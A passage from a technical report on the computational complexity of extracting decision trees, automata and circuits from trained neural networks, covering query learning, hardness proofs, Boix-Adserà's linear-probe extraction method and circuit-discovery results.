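Learning from random examples probably can't be much faster. Any algorithm that uses examples only to estimate averages, as most learning algorithms do, needs d^Ω(log s) time. Also, every k-junta is a tree with at most 2^k leaves, so a fast algorithm for learning trees would also learn juntas quickly.

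Queries help a great deal if the inputs are uniformly distributed. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) uses the influence of an input, which is the probability that the output changes when one draws a random form and then redraws only that answer. In the example, x17 has influence 3/8, x42 and x88 have 1/8 each, and the other 97 inputs have none. Anyone who can run the network can estimate these numbers.

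An earlier greedy method put the most influential input at the root and then did the same in each branch, much as practical tree learners such as C4.5 do. But for some functions with small trees of size s, it has to grow a tree of nearly s^(log s) leaves before it predicts noticeably better than a constant guess.

Blanc and colleagues instead try every input variable whose influence is high enough. They proved that any tree with s leaves can be pruned until each remaining question has influence at least τ at the node where it occurs, and that the pruned tree differs from the original on at most a τ log s fraction of inputs. The influences of a function with an s-leaf tree sum to at most log s, so at most (log s)/τ variables can qualify at any node. For an error of ε, one sets τ = ε/log s, which leaves at most (log s)²/ε candidates. Trying all of them down to a depth of about log(s/ε) takes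 roughly s^(log log s) steps when ε is fixed, times a small polynomial in d. The resulting tree has at most s leaves. A version of the method also works when the function is only close to a small tree.

At s = 1,000, log log s is about 3.3, whereas log s is about 10. But the saving appears only at scale. With 1,000 leaves and an error of 10%, the bound on candidates is about 1,000, so it rules out nothing for a network with 100 inputs. In a note, *Open Problem* (2022), the same group asks for a fully polynomial algorithm.

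Real application forms are not uniformly distributed, so the owner would want to test the assumption before relying on it. A "testable" learner draws a sample from D and may refuse to answer if the sample appears to violate the assumption. If it answers, its result must be good under D, whatever D is. It must not refuse when D is uniform.

This requirement removes most of the advantage of queries. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a testable query learner for trees that takes (d/ε)^O(log(s/ε)) time, so the exponent of d again grows with log s. For juntas, *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) proves that a learner needs d^Ω(k) time even to come within a constant factor of the best k-junta's error. The proof assumes that parities of a few inputs are hard to learn from noisy labels. The search by halving avoids this bound only because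 it assumes that the network is exactly a junta.

### Why small trees are hard to find

Without any assumption about D, finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with queries. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved this in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, settling a question researchers had raised repeatedly since 1993. They showed that a fast query algorithm for trees would give a fast algorithm for vertex cover, a standard NP-complete problem that asks for the fewest points in a graph such that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint.

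The proof uses a graph with d points to define a function with one yes/no variable per point. The function accepts an input only if exactly two variables are yes and an edge joins their points. Any decision tree that computes this function must reject the input whose variables are all no. Suppose some edge has neither endpoint among the variables checked on that input's path. Changing just those two endpoints to yes leaves the path and the output the same, although the function accepts the new input. The variables on the path must therefore form a vertex cover, so a small tree requires a small cover.

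For example, if three points a, b and c have edges from a to b and from b to c, then b alone covers both edges. A tree that starts with b needs five leaves, and one that starts with a needs six.

The proof needs two more steps. The path makes up only a small part of the tree, and the rest could hide the difference between a small cover and a slightly larger one, so Koch and colleagues add copies of the inputs to multiply the cover's contribution. To handle trees that make some mistakes, they choose a distribution concentrated on a small set of inputs that no small tree classifies entirely correctly. The theorem then rules out polynomial-time algorithms even when some constant error rate is allowed, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

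This result does not contradict the almost polynomial algorithm for uniform inputs, because the two assume different input distributions. A graph with 100 points has at most 4,950 edges, so the basic function accepts at most 4,950 of its roughly 10^30 possible inputs. Under the uniform distribution, a single-leaf tree that rejects every input is therefore almost always correct.

Having the weights does not remove the difficulty, because the hard functions have small networks. The basic one needs a single hidden unit per edge. For the edge between points i and j, this unit computes

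max(0, xᵢ + xⱼ − (sum of all other inputs) − 1),

which is 1 on the form for that edge and 0 on every other form. The output unit adds these values up. Anyone can write down this network from the graph without knowing a vertex cover, so its weights contain nothing that the graph does not. A fast method that turned such weights into the smallest tree would solve vertex cover. Koch and colleagues prove the general statement: the problem remains NP-hard for an algorithm that receives full descriptions of the function and the distribution, even if the description of the function is itself a decision tree, only a larger one than necessary.

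Worst-case hardness therefore applies to the owner of a network as well as to a customer who can only query it. Boix-Adserà's method for extracting decision trees quickly avoids this hardness by assuming the linear representation property, which a network like this one need not have.

The theorem has little bearing on shallow trees. The path in the argument above is at least as long as the smallest vertex cover, so the hard cases are deep trees. The exhaustive search described earlier is still manageable for a tree that a person could follow in three or four questions.

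Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that finding a small decision tree remains NP-hard even when the tree may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor, such as two.

The proof starts from a small gap and amplifies it. It combines r copies of a hard function, each with its own inputs, into a function that outputs yes if an odd number of them accept. If a tree for one copy has s leaves, attaching a tree for the second copy to every leaf of the first, and so on, gives a tree with s^r leaves for the combined function. The proof shows that no tree does much better, even with some errors. If one graph requires a tree 1% larger than another does, then with 70 copies the ratio is 1.01^70, or about two. The reduction runs in polynomial time for any fixed r, though the degree grows with r, so this works for any constant factor.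 Larger factors require stronger assumptions than the hardness of NP.

For a fixed error rate, the position on trees is as follows, where s is the number of leaves in the smallest tree that matches the network:

| Access | Distribution | Time | Leaves in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, exhaustive search | any | 2^O(d) | s |
| Random examples, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | any | d^O(log s) | up to d^O(log s) |
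| Queries, Blanc and colleagues | uniform | about d² × s^O(log log s) | s |
| Queries, testable learner | uniform, with a test | d^O(log s) | s |
| Queries or full weights | any | not polynomial, if NP is hard for randomised algorithms | up to any constant times s |

A wide gap remains between "any constant times s" and the d^O(log s) leaves of the 1989 algorithm. Koch and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that this algorithm is optimal even for learners with queries, but the lower bounds for such learners are far from proving it.

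Extracting a different kind of explicit model can help more than accepting a larger tree. The example network is monotone, meaning that changing an answer from no to yes never turns acceptance into rejection. For monotone functions, a list of sufficient conditions is easy to find. The method starts from the all-yes form and switches the answers to no one at a time, undoing any switch that makes the network reject. After 100 runs only x17 and x88 are still yes, which gives the condition "x17 and x88". The next step is to find a form that the network accepts and the list does not yet cover, such as one with x17 and x42 but not x88. The same procedure gives "x17 and x42", and the list is complete. Koch and colleagues point out that for a monotone tree with s leaves this method, which goes back to Valiant, finds a list of at most s conditions in polynomial time. For trees in general, a polynomial-time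 query algorithm returns formulas with three layers of ANDs and ORs, which are harder to read than a tree.

### Automata, one state at a time

To complete the list of conditions, the method needed a form on which the list and the network disagree. Extracting automata depends on the same kind of help. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time. It has a fixed set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and letter, and a set of accepting states.

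*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which recovers an automaton exactly from membership and equivalence queries. An equivalence query proposes an automaton and returns a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

Suppose a network reads strings made only of the letter a and accepts those whose length is a multiple of three, including the empty string. L* keeps a table. Each row is a string that leads to some state, and each column is an ending to add to it. At first the only column is the empty ending, so the table just records the network's output on each string:

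| String | followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| (empty) | accept |
| a | reject |
| aa | reject |

The rows for "a" and "aa" are the same, so L* treats them as one state. It proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the network accepts.

L* now looks for the point at which the automaton went wrong. The automaton is in the same state after "a" and after "aa". But the network rejects "a" followed by another a, and accepts "aa" followed by another a. So these two strings must lead to different states, and the ending "a" tells them apart. With that ending as a second column, the table becomes:

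| String | followed by nothing | followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | reject |

There are now three different rows, and "aaa" has the same row as the empty string. The new automaton has three states in a ring, and this time the equivalence query finds no error. The whole process ran the network on five strings.

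Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, and L* never proposes more states than the smallest correct automaton has. If that automaton has N states, L* needs at most N equivalence queries and a number of membership queries polynomial in N. Later versions use binary search, as in the search for x17, to find the ending of a long counterexample that reveals a new state, so the counterexample's length adds only a logarithmic number of membership queries.

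Membership queries alone are not enough. A network over the letters a and b can accept one particular string of 20 letters and nothing else. Its automaton has only 22 states, but someone without counterexamples may have to try about a million strings before the network accepts one.

### What it costs to check by sampling

The method depends on the equivalence query, which a network does not answer. Comparing two deterministic automata takes polynomial time, a known result cited in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). Comparing an automaton with a recurrent network is much harder. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each symbol.

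In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model with one hidden layer of ReLU units is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton, even given all the weights. If numbers have unlimited precision, a single unit can store a whole stack of symbols in the digits of one fraction. The network can then simulate any computer program, so a test for equivalence would decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

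Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so they have finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle, though still hard in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that a network and an automaton assign to a string, even over a finite set of strings. They say their proof, which encodes a logical formula in the network, extends to finite-precision networks.

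Sampling is the usual way out. Angluin already compared equivalence queries with random sampling in her 1988 paper. One draws random strings, runs both the network and the automaton on them, and uses any disagreement as the counterexample. For a single check, ln(1/δ)/ε strings are enough, as for the fixed tree tested on fresh sentences. But L* makes several checks, and each one is a new chance to accept a bad automaton by luck. The usual correction is to draw

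n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings at the i-th check. The chance of a wrong acceptance at that check is then at most δ/2^i, and these chances add up to at most δ. At ε = δ = 0.05, the first check takes 74 strings and the tenth takes 199.

This takes little computation, but the guarantee is now the PAC one, so extraction can miss a rule that matters only on rare strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, had this problem when they first applied L* to trained recurrent networks. They trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses in strings over 28 characters, the 26 letters and the two brackets. Random strings almost never contain deeply nested, balanced brackets. For example, "((()))" is one of about 480 million strings of length six. With random sampling for the equivalence check, L* reached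 nesting depth 2 for one network and 3 for the other in 400 seconds. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings.

Their own method for finding counterexamples goes beyond query access because it uses the network's internal states. It groups these states into a few clusters, treats the clusters as a second automaton, and looks for strings on which this automaton and the one from L* disagree. The network's output on such a string shows which automaton is wrong. If it is the one from L*, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the clusters need refining. With this method, both extractions reached nesting depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. The method guarantees that each counterexample is real, but not that the final automaton is equivalent to the network.

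Some counterexamples were mistakes by the network. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses accepted "25.net", despite 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction from this network failed: after about three minutes L* had proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and it then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned. L* has no agnostic version in this setting. It tries to reproduce every quirk that a counterexample reveals, so a network with many quirks leads to a large automaton instead of a good small approximation.

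### Probabilities and nested structure

Language models output probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word, so later work extracts probabilistic automata. Some of it extracts weighted automata, in which the weight of a string is a sum over many paths. These are expressive but hard to follow, because the automaton is not in one definite state at any moment. *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) extracts deterministic automata instead. Its algorithm queries the network to build a tree of strings and their probabilities, and merges two states if doing so changes the probability of each string in the tree by at most a threshold μ. It again uses random strings in place of the equivalence query.

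The bound is easy to understand because it applies to whole strings, but it limits absolute error, and long strings have tiny probabilities. If every token has probability 1/2, a 17-token string has a probability of about 8 × 10^-6, so an automaton that gives it probability zero still meets the bound at μ = 10^-5. Baumgartner and Verwer tried thresholds down to 10^-10 on models of network traffic and system logs. For large models, they also allow a cap on the number of states. Once the algorithm reaches the cap, it merges the remaining states whether or not they meet the threshold, so the bound no longer holds.

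Finite automata cannot count brackets to unlimited depth, which program code and arithmetic require. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars for languages in which each symbol always opens a level of nesting, closes one or leaves the depth unchanged. An earlier method for such grammars checked equivalence using the internal states of a recurrent network. The 2026 paper replaces this check with random sampling, using the formula for n(i) above, so its method needs only the network's yes/no outputs and also works on transformers.

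The earlier method also never ran the network on unbalanced strings, and recorded them all as rejected. Da Silva and Yovine tested the effect of this restriction on a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. With the restriction, extraction appeared to work perfectly, producing a two-rule grammar that describes exactly the balanced strings. When they let the learner query the transformer on unbalanced strings too, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries, and the extracted automaton grew from 2 states to 53. The learner chose these queries itself, so they do not measure how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general. But they show that the transformer had not learned the language the grammar describes, even though the grammar matched its behaviour on balanced strings, and that a test on balanced strings alone would have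 missed the difference.

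## What does access to the network's activations add?

If a network's activations linearly represent the intermediate steps of a decision tree, Boix-Adserà's algorithm can extract the tree in polynomial time when the inputs are uniformly distributed. This linear representation property makes it possible to check efficiently whether the activations contain a proposed step. Without an assumption of this kind, full access to the network helps much less, and even finding a small group of neurons that reproduces a single output is NP-hard.

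### The linear representation property

Run the network on an input x and write down the activation of every internal unit. With m units this gives a list of m numbers, φ(x). (Some versions of the definition use only the last hidden layer.) Now take a collection of functions of the input, such as "x17" or "x17 and x42", each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. The network has the linear representation property for this collection, with bound τ, if every function g in it has a weight vector w such that

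w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x, and ‖w‖ ≤ τ.

Here w · φ(x) is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The bound τ excludes features that the activations encode only very weakly. If a unit's value is 0.001 when x17 and x42 both hold and 0 otherwise, a weight of 1,000 recovers the AND, but a tiny disturbance in the activations would change the result. The restriction depends on the product τB, where B is the largest value of ‖φ(x)‖, because multiplying every activation by ten divides the necessary weights by ten.

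For a decision tree, the collection contains one function per node, which is the AND of the answers on the path from the root to that node. The seven functions for the example tree are the constant 1 (for the root, where the path is empty), "x17", "not x17", "x17 and x42", "x17 and not x42", "x17 and not x42 and x88", and "x17 and not x42 and not x88". If the activations represent a node's function and that of one of its two children, they also represent the other child's function, which is the node's function minus the first child's.

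A network can compute a tree without having this property. In the network from the proof that small trees are hard to find, each hidden unit is nonzero on a single form, so any weighted sum of the units is nonzero on at most 4,950 of the 10^30 forms. The answer to a tree's first question, say "x17", is yes on half of all forms, so no weighted sum can match even that first answer. The polynomial-time result therefore does not apply to these networks.

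The evidence that trained networks have the property is mostly indirect. Boix-Adserà lists experiments in which a linear function of the activations recovers the sentiment of a text, the truth of a statement, or the state of the board in a model trained only on the moves of Othello games. Such experiments typically show that the function predicts well on test inputs, whereas the property requires an exact match on every input.

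There are also proofs for some simple cases. Once a network has learned a function of k inputs through gradient-based training, it can represent every other function of those inputs with weights whose norm depends only on k. Before training, some of these functions need a norm that grows as d^Ω(k). The example network may therefore represent "x42 and x88", even though no path of the tree contains this AND. So finding an AND in the activations does not prove that the network uses it.

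### Phase 1: finding the steps

The algorithm first collects ANDs that the activations represent, then builds a tree from them. It tests each candidate AND with a linear probe. It draws random inputs, computes the AND on each, and fits a linear function of the activations, with weights of norm at most τ, to minimise the mean squared error. This is a convex optimisation problem, so it takes polynomial time. The candidate passes if the error is below a set tolerance. The probe needs the network's activations but not its output.

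The tolerance for probe error has to shrink as the ANDs get longer. An AND of five answers is true on 1 in 32 uniformly random forms, so a probe that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only about 3%.

The search then works level by level:

1. Start with the empty AND, which always holds.
2. Extend each AND that has passed by one more answer, yes or no, to a question it does not yet contain.
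3. Probe the extended ANDs and discard those that fail.
4. Repeat until the ANDs are as long as the tree is deep.

Suppose the example network represents the ANDs of answers to x17, x42 and x88 and no others. The first level has 200 candidates, a yes and a no for each question, and six pass. Extending those six gives 1,176 different pairs, of which 12 pass, and extending those 12 gives 2,336 triples. Including the empty AND, the search tests 3,713 of the 1,313,601 ANDs of up to three answers.

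The search can miss a step of the tree only if a probe fails by chance, because every path extends a shorter path whose AND is also in the collection and therefore passes. This is why the property has to cover the internal nodes as well as the leaves.

### Why the search stays small

The search would still be slow if the activations represented too many ANDs. A lemma excludes this. It states that the activations can represent at most

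16 × 8^k × τ²B²

ANDs of k answers, however many inputs the network has.

Boix-Adserà's proof uses determinants, but a shorter argument also starts from the fact that each AND is correlated with a parity. Let the parity of k answers be +1 if an even number of them are yes and −1 otherwise. An AND of those k answers holds on a fraction 2^-k of uniformly random forms. Each of the k answers is the same on all of these forms, so the parity is too. The average of the AND times the parity is therefore 2^-k or −2^-k.

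If a weighted sum of activations equals the AND, the activations must be correlated with this parity. Let w be the weights, and let c be the vector containing, for each unit, the average of its activation times the parity. Then w · c is 2^-k or −2^-k. Because ‖w‖ is at most τ, ‖c‖ must be at least 2^-k/τ.

Parities of different sets of questions are uncorrelated on uniformly random forms. The squared correlations of one unit with all the parities therefore add up to at most the unit's mean squared value, and over all units they add up to at most B². Each set of k questions contributes at least 1/(4^k τ²) to this total, so the total can include at most 4^k τ²B² sets. Each set has 2^k ANDs, one for every combination of yes and no, so there are at most 8^k τ²B² ANDs. The remaining factor of 16 allows for probes that match only approximately.

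In a network with 1,000 units whose values all lie between −1 and 1, B² is at most 1,000, so with τ = 1 the lemma allows about 520 million ANDs of five answers. For 100 inputs this is not much of a restriction, since there are only 2.4 billion such ANDs. For 10,000 inputs there are 2.7 × 10^19, and the limit is still 520 million. The number of inputs, d, affects the running time only when the search extends the surviving ANDs, each of which has at most 2d extensions. The running time therefore grows as a fixed power of d, whereas a search through all ANDs of k answers would take about d^k steps.

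The lemma as printed is false because it allows the probes a mean squared error of up to 2^(-k-2). Suppose the activations are the 100 answers, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, together with a constant 1. For two answers a and b, the sum (1 + a + b)/4 differs from "a and b" by exactly 1/4 on every form, so its mean squared error is 1/16, which is within the tolerance for k = 2. Here τ² is 3/16 and B² is 101, so the lemma's bound is 19,392 ANDs of two answers, but all 19,800 qualify. The discrepancy grows with more inputs.

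The lemma holds with the stricter tolerance 2^(-2k-4), which its proof uses. The algorithm then needs stricter probes than those in the printed version. These probes multiply the running time by a factor polynomial in 2^k, which the theorem below already allows for.

### Phase 2: assembling the tree

The second phase looks for the tree that agrees best with the network among all trees whose paths are in the collected set. For each AND in the set, it estimates from a sample of D

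v = Pr[the AND holds and the network outputs yes] − Pr[the AND holds and the network outputs no].

A leaf at the end of that path scores v if its label is yes and −v if its label is no. Adding up the scores of all the leaves gives 2 × (agreement with the network) − 1, so the best tree is the one with the highest total. If the forms are uniformly distributed, the values for the example network are:

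| AND | Chance that it holds | v |
|---|---|---|
| (always true) | 1 | −1/4 |
| not x17 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| x17 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x17 and x42 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x17 and not x42 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x17, not x42, x88 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| x17, not x42, not x88 | 1/8 | −1/8 |

A single leaf labelled no scores 1/4, or 62.5% agreement. Asking about x17 raises the score to 3/4, or 87.5% agreement. Asking about x42 next leaves it at 3/4, because the two new leaves score 1/4 and 0, which add up to the score of the leaf they replace. The third question, x88, brings the score to 1. A greedy method that added a question only if it improved agreement would stop after x17.

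The algorithm avoids this problem by dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems first and reuses their answers. Starting from the longest ANDs, it finds the best subtree of each permitted size below each AND. That subtree is either a single leaf or a question with two smaller subtrees, whose best versions the algorithm has already found. The running time is polynomial in the number of collected ANDs, the number of inputs and the size of the tree.

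The proof estimates every v to within ε/s, where s is the size of the tree, which requires a number of inputs from D that grows as s²/ε². Fewer inputs are enough if all the estimates use the same sample, because a tree's total score then equals its agreement with the network on that sample. The true tree scores 1, so the algorithm returns a tree that matches the network on every sampled input. The bound for finite classes then applies, as it does for an ordinary learner, so in this method the activations reduce the computation needed but not the amount of data.

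### Running time

For an arbitrary input distribution, the procedure takes time polynomial in d, m, 1/ε, log(1/δ), s, τ, B and 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. For the uniform distribution, the bound does not include 2^r. One run of the network counts as a single step in both bounds.

The factor comes from Phase 1, because both the number of ANDs the lemma allows and the precision the probes need grow exponentially with the length of the ANDs. On uniformly random inputs, the search can stop at a depth of about log(s/ε), where 8^k is only about (s/ε)³, because few inputs go deeper.

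The factor's effect depends on the shape of the tree. In a balanced tree, 2^r is about the number of leaves, and the running time is polynomial for every distribution. The example tree is a chain, in which each question has a leaf on one side. A chain of 30 questions has only 31 leaves, but 8^30 is about 10^27. Boix-Adserà lists removing this factor as an open problem. Le and Weber, who extended the method to graph algorithms in 2026, still gave the running time for trees as polynomial in d and 2^r, and their own algorithm is also exponential in the depth.

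### Recovering random trees from trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks that had learned known trees, using five random trees of each depth from 2 to 5 over 100 yes/no inputs. For each tree, a five-layer ResNet (a network in which each layer adds its output to its input) learned the tree from 100,000 uniformly random labelled examples, or a million at depth 5.

The implementation differed from the algorithm only in how it selected probes. Instead of testing each one against a tolerance, it ranked the probes at each level by their error on 10,000 held-out inputs and kept the best ones. The number it kept, the search width, varied from 10 to 1,000. The table gives part of the results, and its last column shows how often the extracted trees agreed with the trees the networks had learned.

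| Depth | Width | Average number of probes | Share of all possible ANDs | Agreement, five trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 10.7% | 100% for all |
| 3 | 10 | 4,090 | 0.31% | 87% for one, 100% for four |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all |
| 4 | 10 | 6,023 | 0.009% | 74% to 88% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 100 | 71,525 | 0.003% | 87% to 97% |
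| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.022% | 97% for one, 100% for four |

At depth 5, then, probing about one AND in 4,600 was enough to recover four of the five trees completely or almost completely (the published figures are rounded to whole percentages). The fifth tree probably has one wrong leaf, because each leaf at depth 5 receives 1/32, or 3.1%, of uniformly random inputs.

Part of the failure at width 10 was unavoidable, because a full tree of depth 5 has 16 nodes at depth 4 and the search can keep only ten paths. A width of 50 is enough to keep all 16, but it gave only 81% to 91% agreement, so other ANDs must have ranked above some of the correct ones. These may well have been combinations of relevant inputs that are on no path of the tree, since training also makes those easy to read from the activations.

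The experiment supports a weaker claim than the theorem assumes, namely that the right ANDs are among the few hundred or thousand that a probe reads best. Because the search kept a fixed number of ANDs, it did not establish whether the probe's errors were close to zero or how large τ has to be. The test case was also about as favourable as one could choose, since the network had learned a random tree from a million clean, uniformly random examples. Boix-Adserà leaves tests beyond synthetic data to future work.

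### Probing on inputs the network never saw

The theorem assumes that the property holds exactly for every possible input. Phase 1 relies on this because it always probes the network on uniformly random inputs, even when D is a different distribution. In the application-form example, each probe is a form filled in by 100 coin tosses. The network may behave differently on such forms than on real ones, as it may on the half-and-half forms in the search by halving.

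Boix-Adserà considers an approximate version of the property more natural, one that requires only a small mean squared error under some distribution, and he expects the guarantee to extend to it. This is plausible if the distribution is uniform, because the lemma already tolerates small errors there. If it is the distribution of real inputs, the probes must use real inputs too, and the lemma no longer holds because its proof needs uncorrelated parities. Suppose 50 of the answers always agree on real forms. If the activations represent one of them, they represent all 50, along with every AND of those answers. The 2.1 million ANDs of five of these answers would all pass the probe, so for realistic inputs the search must be limited in some other way.

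### Finding circuits is hard even with full access

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain one particular function. Interpretability researchers more often want to know which part of a network, called a circuit, produces a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard circuits are to find in multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) when the searcher knows all the weights. A set of neurons is a "sufficient" circuit if, run in isolation, it gives the same output as the whole network.

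The local version of the problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on one given input. This is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but there may be too many circuits to check them all. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets of size ten. The global version is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on every input, which is closer to what extraction needs. It is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is harder than NP. Checking even one proposed circuit for the global version involves all possible inputs.

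One can efficiently translate a local problem into a question for a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. These solvers often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The global problem has no such efficient translation unless the two classes coincide. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why some circuits appear faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

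The problem stays hard even when the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit are all small, in the sense that no algorithm can confine the exponential part of its running time to these quantities (under a standard assumption). Approximation does not help much either. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of it. For abstract models of biological neurons, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already proved the stronger result that it is PSPACE-hard to come within a logarithmic factor of the smallest sufficient set.

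Adolfi and colleagues also studied "sufficient reasons", which are closer to the explicit models in this report. A sufficient reason for an output is a set of answers that fixes the output whatever the other answers are. If the answer to x17 is no, that answer alone is a sufficient reason for the example network to reject the form. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. If an extracted tree matches the network, the answers along a form's path through the tree are a sufficient reason for its output, although they may not be the smallest one.

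These are worst-case results, like the hardness of finding small trees, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. The linear representation property makes the search easier for trees, but it does not directly help with circuits, because the ANDs it makes available are weighted sums over the whole network and may not belong to any small group of neurons.

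### Problems that become easy

Some weaker searches take polynomial time. For example, checking each neuron in turn finds all those that respond above a threshold to every input in one set and below it to every input in another. Such a neuron is like a linear probe that puts all its weight on one unit.

Another easy problem is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one neuron that it cannot do without. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. If we remove the neurons one at a time in any order, at some point removing a single neuron must change the output, because the whole network gives the right output and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a point in about ten runs for 1,000 neurons, just as halving the answers found x17. The other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary. According to Adolfi and colleagues, the standard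 automated method for circuit discovery is well equipped to find quasi-minimal circuits, since it removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how far such a circuit can be from the smallest one. Their example has six components, whose outputs the network combines by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first outputs x2, the second and third output x1, the fourth and fifth output "x1 XOR x2", and the sixth always outputs 0. Everything except x2 cancels, so the network outputs x2. There are four grades of minimal circuit:

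| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | component 1 |

The locally minimal circuit contains two components that cancel each other. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, so a search that tries one removal at a time cannot remove them. For a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n checks, while finding a locally minimal one takes up to about n². With 1,000 components, that is about ten checks compared with up to about a million.

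Each check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, to establish that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other over a whole region around the chosen inputs. Most methods instead compare the two on samples. On standard image-recognition networks, the circuits from the verified method agreed with the network throughout the region, while circuits found by a sampling-based method could stop agreeing with it after extremely small changes to the input.

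## What if the network's features do not match the terms of the explicit model?

Boix-Adserà's algorithm works when the network's activations contain the steps of the decision tree it is looking for. That match can fail in three ways. There may be no small tree that computes the network's function, so the activations follow a computation of some other form. Several sets of features may describe the same activations equally well. Or the explicit model may use human terms, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and the available data may not distinguish a faithful reading of the activations from a prediction of what people would answer.

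### Functions with no small tree

Le and Weber study functions of graphs. Suppose a network receives a list of the edges between n points and outputs yes if some route of at most two edges leads from point 1 to point n. They prove that every decision tree for this function has exponentially many leaves.

The proof considers only graphs in which every edge touches point 1 or point n, and includes each possible edge with probability 1/2. The answer is no if the edge 1–n is missing and, for each other point v, at least one of the edges 1–v and v–n is missing, which happens with probability ½ × (3/4)^(n−2). A leaf that outputs no has to rule out every route from 1 to n, so its path contains at least n − 1 missing edges, and a random graph reaches it with probability at most 1/2^(n−1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, or about 1.8 × 10^17 for 100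 points.

A short procedure computes the same function. Each point stores one bit, and in every round all points update their bits at once. A point between 1 and n sets its bit to yes if it has an edge to both of them. Point n sets its bit to yes if it has an edge to point 1 or if the bit of any point in between is yes. After two rounds, the bit of point n is the answer. Each point's rule is a small decision tree, and for 100 points the rules have about 400 leaves in total. Le and Weber call this kind of procedure a local-iteration algorithm. A graph neural network has the same structure, since each of its layers updates a state at every point. The explicit class can therefore still be built from readable trees, applied in a loop.

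To extract such a procedure, Le and Weber adapt the two phases of Boix-Adserà's method, probing for paths and then assembling trees. Their version of the linear representation property, "local-iteration alignment", applies to whole runs of the procedure. If the entire update rule is the AND of the answers along a path in one of the trees, then the output after all the rounds must be a weighted sum of the network's activations, with bounded weights.

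Under this condition, their theorem gives a distillation algorithm whose running time is polynomial in s^n and 2^(nlr), among other quantities, where n is the number of points, l is the number of rounds, and s and r are the size and depth of the trees. The algorithm is efficient only when the graph size and the number of rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow. With six points, six rounds and trees of depth 3, 2^(nlr) is 2^108. Combining all the rounds into one ordinary tree would be worse, because its depth can reach r^l, which is 729 here. The two-edge example falls outside the efficient range because the rule for point n is a chain of n − 1 questions.

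Fixing the size of the graph also makes the problem much easier. Six points have 15 possible edges, so with a starting bit at each point there are only about two million inputs, and one could tabulate the network's output on all of them. Le and Weber also allow rules that depend on many extra inputs that do not enlarge the graph, and the theorem is useful in that case.

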